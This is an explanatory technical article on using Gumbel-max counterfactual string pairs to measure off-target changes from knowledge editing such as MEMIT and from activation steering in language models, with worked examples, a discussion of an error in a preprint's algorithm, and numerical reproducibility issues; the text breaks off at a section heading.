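# Measuring off-target changes from steering and knowledge editing with paired counterfactual strings

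## Why two samples from a model cannot show what an intervention changed

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers sometimes alter a finished model to correct a factual error or make its answers more honest, and they want to know what else changed. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to find out. They take a text that the model produced before the alteration and work out what the altered model would have produced with the same random draws. The second text is the paired counterfactual string of the first (a "string" is a piece of text).

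We can't compare two models simply by sampling some text from each and looking at the differences, because models produce text with some randomness.

### From text to a sampled token

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a long list of numbers that represents that text, and a last layer turns the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the program converts them into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

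p(w) = exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v))

Here ℓ(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The first random step is when a sampler draws one token according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, repeating this until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. Each draw becomes part of the input for all later ones, so if the first draw sends a biography towards sport, the probabilities for the next twenty tokens are those of a text about sport.

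Users can adjust how a model samples tokens. Every logit is divided by a temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens. (Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a k of 20 for one of its chat models.) These settings apply fixed arithmetic to the logits, and Ravfogel and colleagues count such steps as part of the model's computation. The rest of the sampling process is the sampling noise, the random numbers that, together with the probabilities, determine which token is chosen.

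### What editing and steering should leave alone

*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that models need knowledge editing because their knowledge is frozen after training, and some of it is wrong or goes out of date. Editing can make a model name Claudia Sheinbaum as the president of Mexico, for example, without the expense of retraining it. Steering changes the numbers inside the network while it generates text, to encourage a behaviour such as truthfulness.

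Steering and knowledge editing are both interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activations. The model before the change is the original model, and the model after it is the intervened model. People who intervene generally want the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. Someone who updates a model's knowledge of who is president of Mexico doesn't want to change its arithmetic. Tests of the original model are also only informative about the intervened model if the rest of its behaviour is preserved.

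Editing a fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the model should also place the museum in Italy, and would be inconsistent if it still placed it in France. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, describes the goal of editing as encoding one fact without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge, which is too strict if taken literally. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two tests, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that check whether an edit also updates the facts that depend on it.

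An off-target change is a change in output that the intervention was not meant to cause and that does not follow from the intended change. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, changing its country from France to Italy is on target, but changing an unrelated chemist's birth year is off target. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) distinguishes off-target changes to other facts about the edited entity, such as the Louvre's opening hours, from those to unrelated matters, such as mathematical reasoning or judging the sentiment of a review. The definition leaves some cases unclear, such as whether a Louvre in Rome should also have had an Italian founder.

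### Two identical copies

Comparing a continuation from the original model with one from the intervened model, given the same unrelated prompt, cannot show what the intervention changed off-target.

Two samples from a model, one drawn before an intervention and one after, will differ, but they would have differed without the intervention too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an evaluator comparing the accuracy of two models without knowing that they are identical copies. Each copy draws its tokens with its own random numbers, so on some prompts one copy answers correctly and the other doesn't. The evaluator may need a great many answers to conclude with any confidence that the two are equally accurate.

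If an edit silently fails and changes no weights, the original and "edited" models will still produce different sentences when sampled separately. Anyone who compares those sentences will see differences that look like side effects of the edit.

Sampling noise is large in practice. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 times on the same 164 programming problems, and its best run scored 18.3 percentage points above its worst. The effect is even stronger for whole sentences, because two samples must agree at every token to match. Even if they had a 90% chance of matching at each token, they would match on all of 25 tokens only about 7% of the time.

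A natural fix is to measure the noise first and subtract it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar comparison in related research that alters the prompt rather than the model. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 14.9% figure alone is therefore not good evidence of gender bias. The researchers also sampled repeatedly from unchanged prompts, reasoning that a real effect should exceed the variation among those samples.

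That advice is sound, and it would catch the failed edit, but it works less well for measuring a small intervention. If an intervention raises the second logit by 0.2 in the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities shift from 67%, 24% and 9% to roughly 63%, 28% and 9%, so none moves by more than four points. Two separate draws from the original model disagree 49% of the time, while separate draws from the original and intervened models disagree 50% of the time. Telling those rates apart reliably would take something like ten thousand pairs of draws for each.

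The subtraction can also give a negative result when the intervention changes the model drastically. Suppose a much cruder intervention forces the model to pick the first token every time. A draw from the original model and a draw from the altered one then disagree in only a third of cases, less often than two draws from the original model do.

With enough separate samples, one can still estimate any average property of each model, such as its accuracy or how often it mentions Rome, and compare the averages. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the expected difference in accuracy is the same whether or not the two models share their random numbers. But the averages don't show how the intervention changed any particular sentence.

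### Removing the noise with greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling by always taking the token with the highest probability. Two identical copies of a model then produce identical texts, so any difference between the original and the intervened model must come from the intervention.

(In practice "identical" takes some engineering. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, the company ran one prompt greedily 1,000 times on a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. The cause was rounding. A server groups the requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. Once the company fixed that order, all 1,000 texts matched.)

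Greedy decoding shows only one of the texts a model could produce for a prompt, and that text can be quite unrepresentative. In an example from Song and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered a school-level maths question correctly under greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. Someone who saw only the greedy answer would have badly misjudged what the model's users normally see.

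Comparing a single text from before and after an intervention can miss a real shift or exaggerate a tiny one. In the three-token example, raising the second logit by 0.2 still leaves the first token ranked highest, so the greedy text doesn't change and the shift goes unnoticed. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift is enough to change which one ranks highest, and the greedy text then continues differently. The result of the comparison depends heavily on where these near-ties occur.

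Many current models are also not meant to be decoded greedily. Qwen warns against greedy decoding when its Qwen3 models reason before answering, because it can worsen their performance and cause endless repetition. Some providers don't let users choose greedy decoding at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets.

The most important objection to greedy decoding here is that it cannot show how an edit would have changed a sentence already sampled from the original model. That sentence is almost certainly not the original model's greedy output, so greedy text from the intervened model has no connection to it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that many analyses of intervened models nevertheless rely on greedy decoding.

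### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which makes clear what kind of question this is. The scheme is still in use, for instance in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). One of the standard examples is a headache and an aspirin.

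- **Association** (seeing). Do people who took aspirin report relief more often than people who didn't? Records of what happened are enough to answer this. In symbols it is P(y | x), the probability of relief y given that we observe aspirin x.
- **Intervention** (doing). If people take aspirin, will their headaches go? Records alone won't do, since the people who reach for aspirin may have had worse headaches to begin with. A randomised trial will. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)).
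- **Counterfactual** (imagining). This person took aspirin and the headache went. Would it have gone anyway? The general form is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that in fact x′ and y′ occurred.

A trial can't answer the last question, because nobody can take the same patient back to the same afternoon and withhold the pill. A bigger trial doesn't help either. Suppose half the patients who take aspirin recover, and so do half of those who don't. Aspirin may do nothing, in which case the patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure everyone whose headache would have continued and prolong everyone else's, in which case this patient recovered only because of the pill. The second explanation is far-fetched, but both fit the trial data.

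The same three kinds of question apply to language models. "How often do the original model's texts about the Louvre also mention Paris?" is a question about association. "What does the edited model write?" is a question about intervention, which we can answer by applying the edit, sampling new texts and describing them. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, these texts are new observations, unrelated to any text the original model produced. "What would this sentence have been under the edit?" is a counterfactual question about a sentence that already exists. More samples from the edited model can't answer it, just as a larger trial can't show what would have happened to the single patient.

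Unlike a patient's afternoon, a language model's run can be repeated exactly. All the randomness in a text comes from random numbers that the computer generated and can use again. One way to reuse them is to fix the "seed" of the random number generator. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) explains that a shared seed supplies the same numbers at every step, whatever the prompt. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe such runs as possible worlds in which "everything is equal except" the model. Two identical copies of a model that share these numbers always produce the same text, so the failed edit from earlier would correctly show no effect.

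As in the headache trial, we still have to assume something, in this case the rule that turns random numbers into tokens. Two sampling procedures can give every token the same probability but use different rules, so they may give different answers about what a given sentence would have been. Ravfogel and colleagues assume one rule, Gumbel-max sampling, which also lets them work backwards from a finished text to noise that could have produced it.

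They wanted to use the resulting pairs to test interventions that researchers already employ: knowledge editing, steering, and instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions being followed. If these interventions are as precise as people hope, a sentence on an unrelated subject, such as one that begins like a random Wikipedia article, should barely change. Holding the noise fixed makes it possible to measure how much such sentences change. It is harder to tell how much of the measured distance comes from an imprecise intervention and how much from the way one different token alters everything after it.

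## Recovering the sampling noise and generating the paired string

Gumbel-max sampling keeps a model and its noise apart: the model supplies logits, the computer supplies random numbers, and a fixed rule combines them.

### The Gumbel-max trick

At each step the sampler draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total:

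next token = argmax_w [ℓ(w) + G(w)]

"Argmax" means the w that makes the bracketed expression largest. The numbers G(w) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. About nine draws in ten fall between −1.1 and 3. To generate one, a computer draws V uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log V).

This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, so its outputs have the same distribution as those of any other correct sampler.

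A short proof replaces each total s with a time e^(−s), so that the largest total becomes the shortest time. With Gumbel noise, the time for token w behaves like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter that clicks at an average rate of exp(ℓ(w)). Picking the largest total is then the same as running one counter per token and picking the token whose counter clicks first. The chance that a particular counter clicks first is its share of the combined rate, exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)), which is the softmax formula.

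The race also shows how to work backwards from a sampled token to noise that could have produced it. Write Z for the combined rate, Σ exp(ℓ(v)). The time of the first click depends on Z but not on which counter clicked, so the winning total follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Z, written Gumbel(log Z), whichever token wins. Geiger counters also have no memory, so the ones that haven't clicked yet behave as if they had just started. The losing totals are therefore still independent Gumbel draws, each shifted by its own token's logit, except that none can exceed the winning total.

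Maddison derives these facts algebraically in the post *Gumbel Machinery*. He wrote it in response to the blogger Laurent Dinh, who had asked whether one could draw the Gumbel values that produced a given sampled outcome.

### A text as a function of its noise

A language model applies the rule once per token. With θ for the model's parameters and t for the position in the text, the whole process is:

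w_t = argmax_v [ℓ_θ(v | w_1, …, w_(t−1)) + G_t(v)]

Each token is a deterministic function of the earlier tokens, the parameters and that step's noise. The noise for a text is a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, so a 25-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 1.25 million noise values.

Equations of this kind make up a structural equation model, also called a structural causal model. The model has independent noise variables and a function that computes each observed quantity from its causes and its noise. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built one with Gumbel noise to estimate how a patient's recorded illness would have gone if a computer-trained policy had chosen the treatments. They wanted doctors to be able to inspect the cases where the estimate differed most from the recorded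 course. They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients.

In a language model, the edit or steering vector corresponds to the new treatment policy. It replaces the function that computes the logits and leaves the noise table unchanged. The paired counterfactual string is the text generated with the new function and the original noise table.

### Two ways to make a pair

The easy way to generate paired strings is to draw a noise table, keep it, and run both models on it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* uses stored noise to work out how a model's story would have unfolded if the protagonist had been "Captain Maeve". It changes a token that the model has already produced and leaves the model itself unchanged.

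Often the text a model produced was saved, but the random numbers used to sample it were not. To find out how an edit would have changed that text, hindsight sampling draws a noise table from the distribution of tables that could have produced the text, then runs the intervened model with that table.

If the original model sampled the text, both routes give the same distribution of pairs, because drawing noise and computing a text from it produces each combination of noise and text as often as sampling a text and then drawing noise that fits it.

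Hindsight sampling follows the general steps for computing a counterfactual: infer the noise from what happened, change the model, and compute the new outcome. Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) gives a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the same steps to evaluate a new policy from records of an old one.

### Inferring the noise

The simplest method is to draw noise for every token and repeat until the observed token is selected. The first draw that selects it is a fair sample of the noise that could have produced it. Maddison gives code for this, but it is slow when the observed token was unlikely. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000 attempts on average, each with fresh noise for the entire vocabulary.

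Algorithm 1 in the published version of the paper by Ravfogel and colleagues avoids the retries by using the facts from the race. For each position in the observed text:

1. Run the original model on the preceding tokens to get the logits, and compute Z.
2. Draw the observed token's total from Gumbel(log Z). Call it S.
3. For every other token v, draw a total from Gumbel(ℓ(v)), restricted to values below S.
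4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is the noise for that position.

Step 3 takes one draw per token, with no retries, however unlikely the observed text was. If g is an ordinary draw from Gumbel(ℓ(v)), then −log(e^(−g) + e^(−S)) is a draw from the restricted distribution. *TACC* (2026), which uses Gumbel noise for counterfactuals about other kinds of categorical outcome, gives an equivalent formula that starts from a uniform random number.

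In the second half of the procedure, the intervened model generates the new text from the same prompt. At each position, the sampler adds the recovered noise for that position to the intervened model's logits and picks the token with the largest total. If the new text is longer than the original, the sampler draws fresh noise for the extra positions, because the original text contains no information about the noise there.

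Recovering the noise uses the original model's logits on the original text, whereas the intervened model generates the paired string by continuing from its own output. After the two texts diverge, the noise recovered at the tenth position is still used at the tenth position, even if the sentences are by then about different things.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the observed text contains token 2. We can use the log-probabilities as logits, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Then Z is 1 and log Z is 0.

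Suppose step 2 draws a total of 0.5 for token 2, and the ordinary draws for tokens 1 and 3 in step 3 are 3.47 and −0.75. The formula lowers these to 0.45 and −1.0, both below the ceiling of 0.5. Subtracting the log-probabilities from the three totals gives the noise, which we can then add to the log-probabilities of two intervened models.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
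| Log-probability | −0.511 | −1.204 | −2.303 |
| Drawn total | 0.450 | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| Recovered noise | 0.961 | 1.704 | 1.303 |
| New total if the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.268 | **0.788** | −1.000 |
| New total if the probabilities become 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **0.604** | 0.095 | −1.000 |

The first intervention makes token 2 likelier, and token 2 wins again. The second makes it less likely, and token 1 overtakes it.

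Other noise values also fit the observation. If step 2 had drawn a larger total for token 2, or step 3 a smaller one for token 1, token 2 could still have been chosen under the second intervention. Across all the noise that fits the observation, token 2 is still chosen two times in three. Token 1 replaces it in about 30% of cases, and token 3 in the remaining 3%. Token 3 can replace it because token 3's probability, though unchanged, has risen relative to token 2's. Under the first intervention, token 2 is always still chosen, because its total goes up while the others fall or stay the same.

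So a text without recorded noise has a distribution of counterfactual strings, and hindsight sampling returns one draw from it. Anyone who wants to know what an edit would have done to a particular sentence should repeat the procedure and look at several draws. If the noise was recorded, there is only one counterfactual string under the Gumbel-max rule.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Nucleus sampling, like top-k sampling, discards the less likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least some threshold, such as 0.9. Both methods fit the scheme if we set the logit of each discarded token to minus infinity. A discarded token then can't be chosen, whatever the noise, and the rest of the procedure is the same except that Z is summed over only the remaining tokens.

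The inference has to use the same settings the model used to write the text. If the text contains a token that top-k would have discarded, no noise could have produced it, so there is none to recover.

The observed token also gives no information about a discarded token's noise, because the discarded token could not have been chosen whatever its noise was. Its noise should be an ordinary, unrestricted Gumbel draw, which matters if the intervention brings the token back into the permitted set.

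The larger effect is that a cutoff can make a tiny intervention look drastic. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19, the observed token is the second, and the intervention swaps the last two numbers. Under full sampling, the paired string keeps the second token about 90% of the time. Under top-k sampling with k = 2, that token is no longer permitted, so it is always replaced. The output really does change for users who sample this way, but the change is due as much to the cutoff as to the edit.

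### Texts that the model did not write

The algorithm works whether a person or the model wrote the text. Given a person's sentence, it returns noise with which the model would have written that sentence. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recover noise from a pupil's summary of a reading passage, then replay it with a prompt that asks for a version deserving a different mark. They aim to produce an improved summary that still resembles the pupil's own.

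The recovered noise does carry information about the text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replaying it raised the similarity between the original and rewritten summaries from 0.314 to 0.560, on a scale where 1 means identical. After the researchers had further trained the model on pupils' writing, similarity rose to 0.795, although the rewrites then mostly ignored the requested mark. (A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse summaries, fixed that at some cost in similarity.)

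McNichols and colleagues caution that the model is only a stand-in for the real author, since a pupil plans and revises and doesn't pick words by adding Gumbel noise to logits. They found that a model without the extra training assigns low probability to pupils' writing, and that the noise recovered with it is then "residual-like rather than meaningful", because much of it reflects the mismatch between model and author. Texts sampled from the original model avoid this problem, so they are safer for measuring an intervention.

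Their algorithm also departs from exact hindsight sampling. It multiplies the replayed noise by an adjustable factor (0.1 or 0.05 in the main comparisons), and it avoids computing Z by drawing the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel restricted to values large enough to lift that token above the highest logit. This guarantees that the observed token wins, but the noise doesn't quite follow the correct distribution. In the worked example, with the multiplier at 1, token 2 would still be chosen after the second intervention about 70% of the time instead of 67%. The difference hardly matters for rewriting homework, where a little extra similarity may even be welcome, but it would be a flaw in a measuring instrument.

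### An error in the preprint's algorithm

Ravfogel and colleagues changed their algorithm between the November 2024 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2025. The preprint's second version drew the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, then restricted the other tokens' totals to lie below the observed token's total. The published version draws the observed token's total from Gumbel(log Z), so its noise, which is the total minus the logit ℓ(w), follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Z − ℓ(w) = −log p(w).

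The shift accounts for the token having been sampled. An unlikely token needs high noise to have the highest total, so seeing it in the text is evidence that its noise was high. The shift is 1.2 for a token with probability 0.3 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. The preprint's rule ignores this evidence and gives the observed token only average noise. It then lowers all the other totals enough that the observed token's total is still the highest.

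The earlier rule should make tokens switch too often. (This is an inference from the two algorithms, not a measurement. Printed algorithms sometimes differ from the code behind the experiments, so the preprint's results may or may not have had this fault.)

The race shows why. Let the observed token w click at time T, and let another token v click later, at T + X. Write r(v) for the factor by which the intervention multiplies the probability of v. The intervention speeds up each counter by its factor, so the new times are T/r(w) and (T + X)/r(v). Token v overtakes if

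X < T · (r(v)/r(w) − 1)

The delay X has the same distribution under both rules, so they differ only in T. The larger T is, the easier it is to overtake w. In the correct version, T is the time of the first click among all the counters, which averages 1 when the logits are log-probabilities. In the preprint's version, T is the waiting time for w's counter alone, without conditioning on it clicking first. This averages 1/p(w), which is always longer.

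Let c be the sum of p(v) · (r(v)/r(w) − 1) over all tokens v whose probability rose by a larger factor than that of w. It follows that the observed token survives with probability 1/(1 + c) under the published rule and p(w)/(p(w) + c) under the preprint's. For the second intervention in the worked example, c is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the survival rate is 67% under the published rule and 37.5% under the preprint's.

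The error is proportionally worst for small interventions, which people most want to measure. When c is tiny, the preprint's rule multiplies the rate of switching by roughly 1/p(w). For example, if the observed token had a probability of 0.1 and c is 0.01, the token should switch 1% of the time but switches 9% of the time. The two rules almost agree for tokens that the model was nearly certain of.

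A result from Oberst and Sontag gives a way to catch such mistakes. They prove that counterfactual outcomes, averaged over everything the original process might have produced, have the same distribution as outcomes from running the new process by itself. For language models, counterfactual strings taken together should therefore have the same distribution as ordinary samples from the intervened model.

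In the example, the original model produces token 2 in 30% of texts, and the second intervention never changes another token into token 2. The published rule keeps token 2 in two thirds of those texts, or 20% of all texts, which matches the intervened model's probability of 0.2. The preprint's rule keeps it in only about 11% of all texts. Strings generated with the preprint's rule are therefore not faithful samples from the intervened model, so they can't be the correct counterfactuals for the original texts.

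### Running the procedure with an unchanged model

A more basic check is to infer the noise from a text and replay it in the same, unchanged model, which must reproduce the text. At the first position, the logits are the same, and the recovered noise selects the observed token by construction. The second position therefore has the same context, and the same reasoning applies at every later position through the end-of-text token. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) states that, for a single step with the same logits, the observed outcome has a counterfactual probability of 1 and every other outcome has a probability of 0.

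The check is good at finding ordinary programming mistakes, such as noise shifted by one position or a temperature applied in only one half of the procedure. It can't find the preprint's error, because the preprint's rule also guarantees that the observed token wins. Passing the check shows that the noise is compatible with the text, but only the comparison with ordinary samples tests whether the noise has the right distribution.

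On real hardware, an unchanged model can fail the check even when the method is correct, because of the rounding differences that Thinking Machines found on shared servers. Fixing the seed doesn't remove these differences because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets developers set a seed but warns them that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

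Hindsight sampling has its own source of numerical mismatch, even on a private machine with no other users. The natural way to infer the noise is to run the finished text through the model in one pass and read the logits at every position, whereas replaying the noise requires generating one token at a time. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but the hardware may group the additions differently, in which case the logits differ slightly.

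Small discrepancies change the sampled token only when the top two scores are close. In the worked example, token 2 led token 1 by 0.05. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit of that size the other way could reverse the result. Usually the lead is bigger and the token stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore recommends looking at token probabilities across repeated runs, which can reveal variation before any token changes.

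When a token does change, the tokens after it usually change too. *LLM-42* (2026) compared repeated runs and found that, for most requests, the outputs agreed again for close to zero tokens after their first mismatch. One rounding error near the start of a text can therefore produce a pair that looks like the result of a substantial edit.

Earlier work cited in *Beyond Reproducibility* found that higher precision makes such flips rarer, but eliminating them requires the logits to be identical in both runs. *LLM-42* shows that it is enough for each position in the text to use the same order of additions in every run, even if different positions use different orders. Hindsight sampling could meet this condition by computing the original logits token by token, with the same software and batch size that will later generate the new text.

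Failing that, researchers can measure the numerical error by running the complete procedure with a steering vector of zero, or with a reloaded copy of the original weights, and counting how many texts change. Any distance between each original text and its regenerated version is numerical error, so a distance of similar size after a real intervention is not evidence of an off-target change.

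## What the tested interventions change inside the model

Ravfogel and colleagues made paired strings for the fact-editing method MEMIT, two steering methods, and instruction tuning. We can predict from how each one works, before looking at any strings, how much it should disturb a sentence on an unrelated subject. That depends largely on whether the change varies with the text. An edit can be keyed to one subject, so that it does almost nothing when that subject is absent, or it can alter the computation at every token.

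The tested models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, are transformers, which build up their representation of a text in layers (48 in GPT2-XL and 32 in LLaMA3-8b). At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers h, and every layer adds two more lists to it:

new h = h + a + m

Attention produces the list a, using several parallel units called heads to bring in information from earlier positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) produces the list m, using only the numbers at its own position. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the logits. MEMIT changes how some MLPs compute m, one steering method changes a, and the other changes h directly.

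### MEMIT

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method designed to write thousands of facts into a model at once. Each fact has a subject (the Louvre), a relation ("is located in") and an object (Paris).

Researchers first looked for where a model retrieves facts about a subject. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name.

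MEMIT treats each of these MLPs as a store of keys and values. The MLP's final step multiplies a list of numbers k by a weight matrix W. At the last token of "Louvre", k is the key that encodes the subject, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model has stored about it. Editing the fact takes three steps:

1. Find a vector which, added to h at the subject's last token, makes the model continue with "Rome". MEMIT finds it by gradient descent, using several random openings before the sentence so that the vector works in different contexts.
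2. Run the model on the subject after such openings, and average the keys at its last token.
3. Change W so that this key produces the new value, while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

The third step has an exact solution, which minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix to add to W, K₁ contains the new keys as columns, and R contains the gaps between the values we want and the values the old weights give. C₀ preserves existing associations and equals λ times the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues estimated this average from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia articles and set λ to 15,000. When MEMIT edits several layers, it edits them in order, and each edit closes an equal share of the gap. Δ has low rank, meaning that it can change the output in only as many independent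 directions as there are new facts.

(MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, edits one fact at a time and requires the new key to give exactly the new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same objective, except that MEMIT relaxes this requirement to a least-squares fit.)

The formula also tells us what the edit does to other text. For a single new fact with key k* and gap r, it simplifies so that the change in the MLP's output for any key k is

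Δk = r · (k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k) / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*)

Every token in every text therefore gets the same vector r, multiplied by a number that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited one. C₀ reduces the weight, in this overlap, of directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose keys had only two entries and C₀ were diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because ordinary text uses the first entry much more. If the Louvre's key is (2, 2), the edit adds 80% of r at the Louvre and 0.8% of r at an ordinary key of (2, 0). If both diagonal entries were 1, the ordinary key would get 44% of r.

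We can estimate the typical overlap in a real model because C₀ is an average over ordinary keys. If the Louvre's key is about as unusual as the average key, the root-mean-square change at an ordinary token is smaller than the change at the Louvre by a factor of the square root of the number of entries in the key. Keys in GPT2-XL have 6,400 entries, so an ordinary token should get about 1/80 of the change at the Louvre. A more unusual subject would disturb other text even less. For a single fact, λ doesn't affect this ratio because raising λ reduces both changes in the same proportion.

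Some changes can be large even when the average is an eightieth. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found overlap between stored facts in every language model it examined, and showed that the amount of overlap determines how much an edit interferes with other knowledge. The overlaps were centred on zero with heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely interact and a few interact strongly. We should therefore expect MEMIT, on unrelated text, to leave most paired strings identical to the originals and change a few substantially.

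The edit should be less precise for text about the Louvre itself. The key encodes the subject but not the question, so the edit adds much the same vector to "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre first opened in". A vector that makes the model output "Rome" for the first prompt may well alter its answer to the second. The edit can also miss prompts it should affect, such as "The most famous museum in Rome is the", which doesn't contain the key. Meng and colleagues note that an association and its converse need separate edits.

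Testing with Wikipedia sentences also favors MEMIT, because the preservation term comes from Wikipedia text and the edit therefore disturbs that kind of text least. Code or a language that is rare on Wikipedia may use directions that C₀ hardly protects.

### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for making a model answer more truthfully without retraining it. A simple classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. The method uses this information to steer the model's output.

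They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to build 5,918 pairs, each a question with a true or false answer. They ran the model on each pair and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from that output whether the answer was true. Many probes did no better than chance on answers held back from training, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

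The intervention changes only the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of them, the researchers computed a direction θ, which points from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. They also computed σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. While the model generates text, each chosen head's output changes as follows:

new output = output + α σ θ

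The model then uses a matrix to convert the head's output to the size of h and adds the result to h, as the original model does. The strength α is the number of standard deviations to shift by. For LLaMA-7B, the researchers chose K = 48 of the 1,024 heads and α = 15.

A shift of fifteen standard deviations is large, and no theory predicts how large it should be, so users have to find a suitable α by trial and error. The model keeps repeating misconceptions if α is too low, and if α is too high it increasingly answers "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but is unhelpful.

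The vector α σ θ does not depend on the text. Li and colleagues point out that the method therefore adds one constant vector to h in each layer, however many heads it changes. Developers can store this vector permanently in the layer's bias, a constant that many networks already add to their outputs, and the researchers released a model edited this way. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that adding a steering vector in an MLP layer is equivalent to changing the layer's bias.

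The important difference between MEMIT and steering is whether the change depends on the input, rather than whether it is made to weights or activations. MEMIT adds a matrix that multiplies the key, so its effect vanishes when the key doesn't overlap with the edited one. Inference-time intervention adds the same constant for every input, so it moves the model's representation of a sentence about moths exactly as far in the edited layer as its representation of a conspiracy theory. When the shift is in the bias, it also applies to the tokens of the prompt.

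We should therefore expect logits to change at every step in every text. The size of the change is harder to predict, because later layers may amplify the shift or barely respond to it. When Li and colleagues steered along a random direction at a strength of 20, next-token probabilities on ordinary web text hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.02, where 0 means identical distributions). The truthful direction at the same strength gave 0.27. Directions useful for steering are ones that later layers respond to, so they are also likely to affect unrelated text.

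More recent evidence suggests that effective steering vectors can be much larger than the activation changes that prompts cause. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared vectors that made models perform a task, such as translating into Spanish, with the natural change in activations when a prompt leads the model to do the task. The vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, and they had little effect when shrunk to that length. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, and they built the vectors by a different method, so the ratios may not hold for truthfulness.

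The steered model that Ravfogel and colleagues link to is a version of LLaMA3-8b-Instruct, so it has had instruction tuning as well as the truthfulness shift. If they compared it with the base LLaMA3-8b, the paired strings reflect both changes, and we can't attribute the differences to steering alone.

### MiMiC

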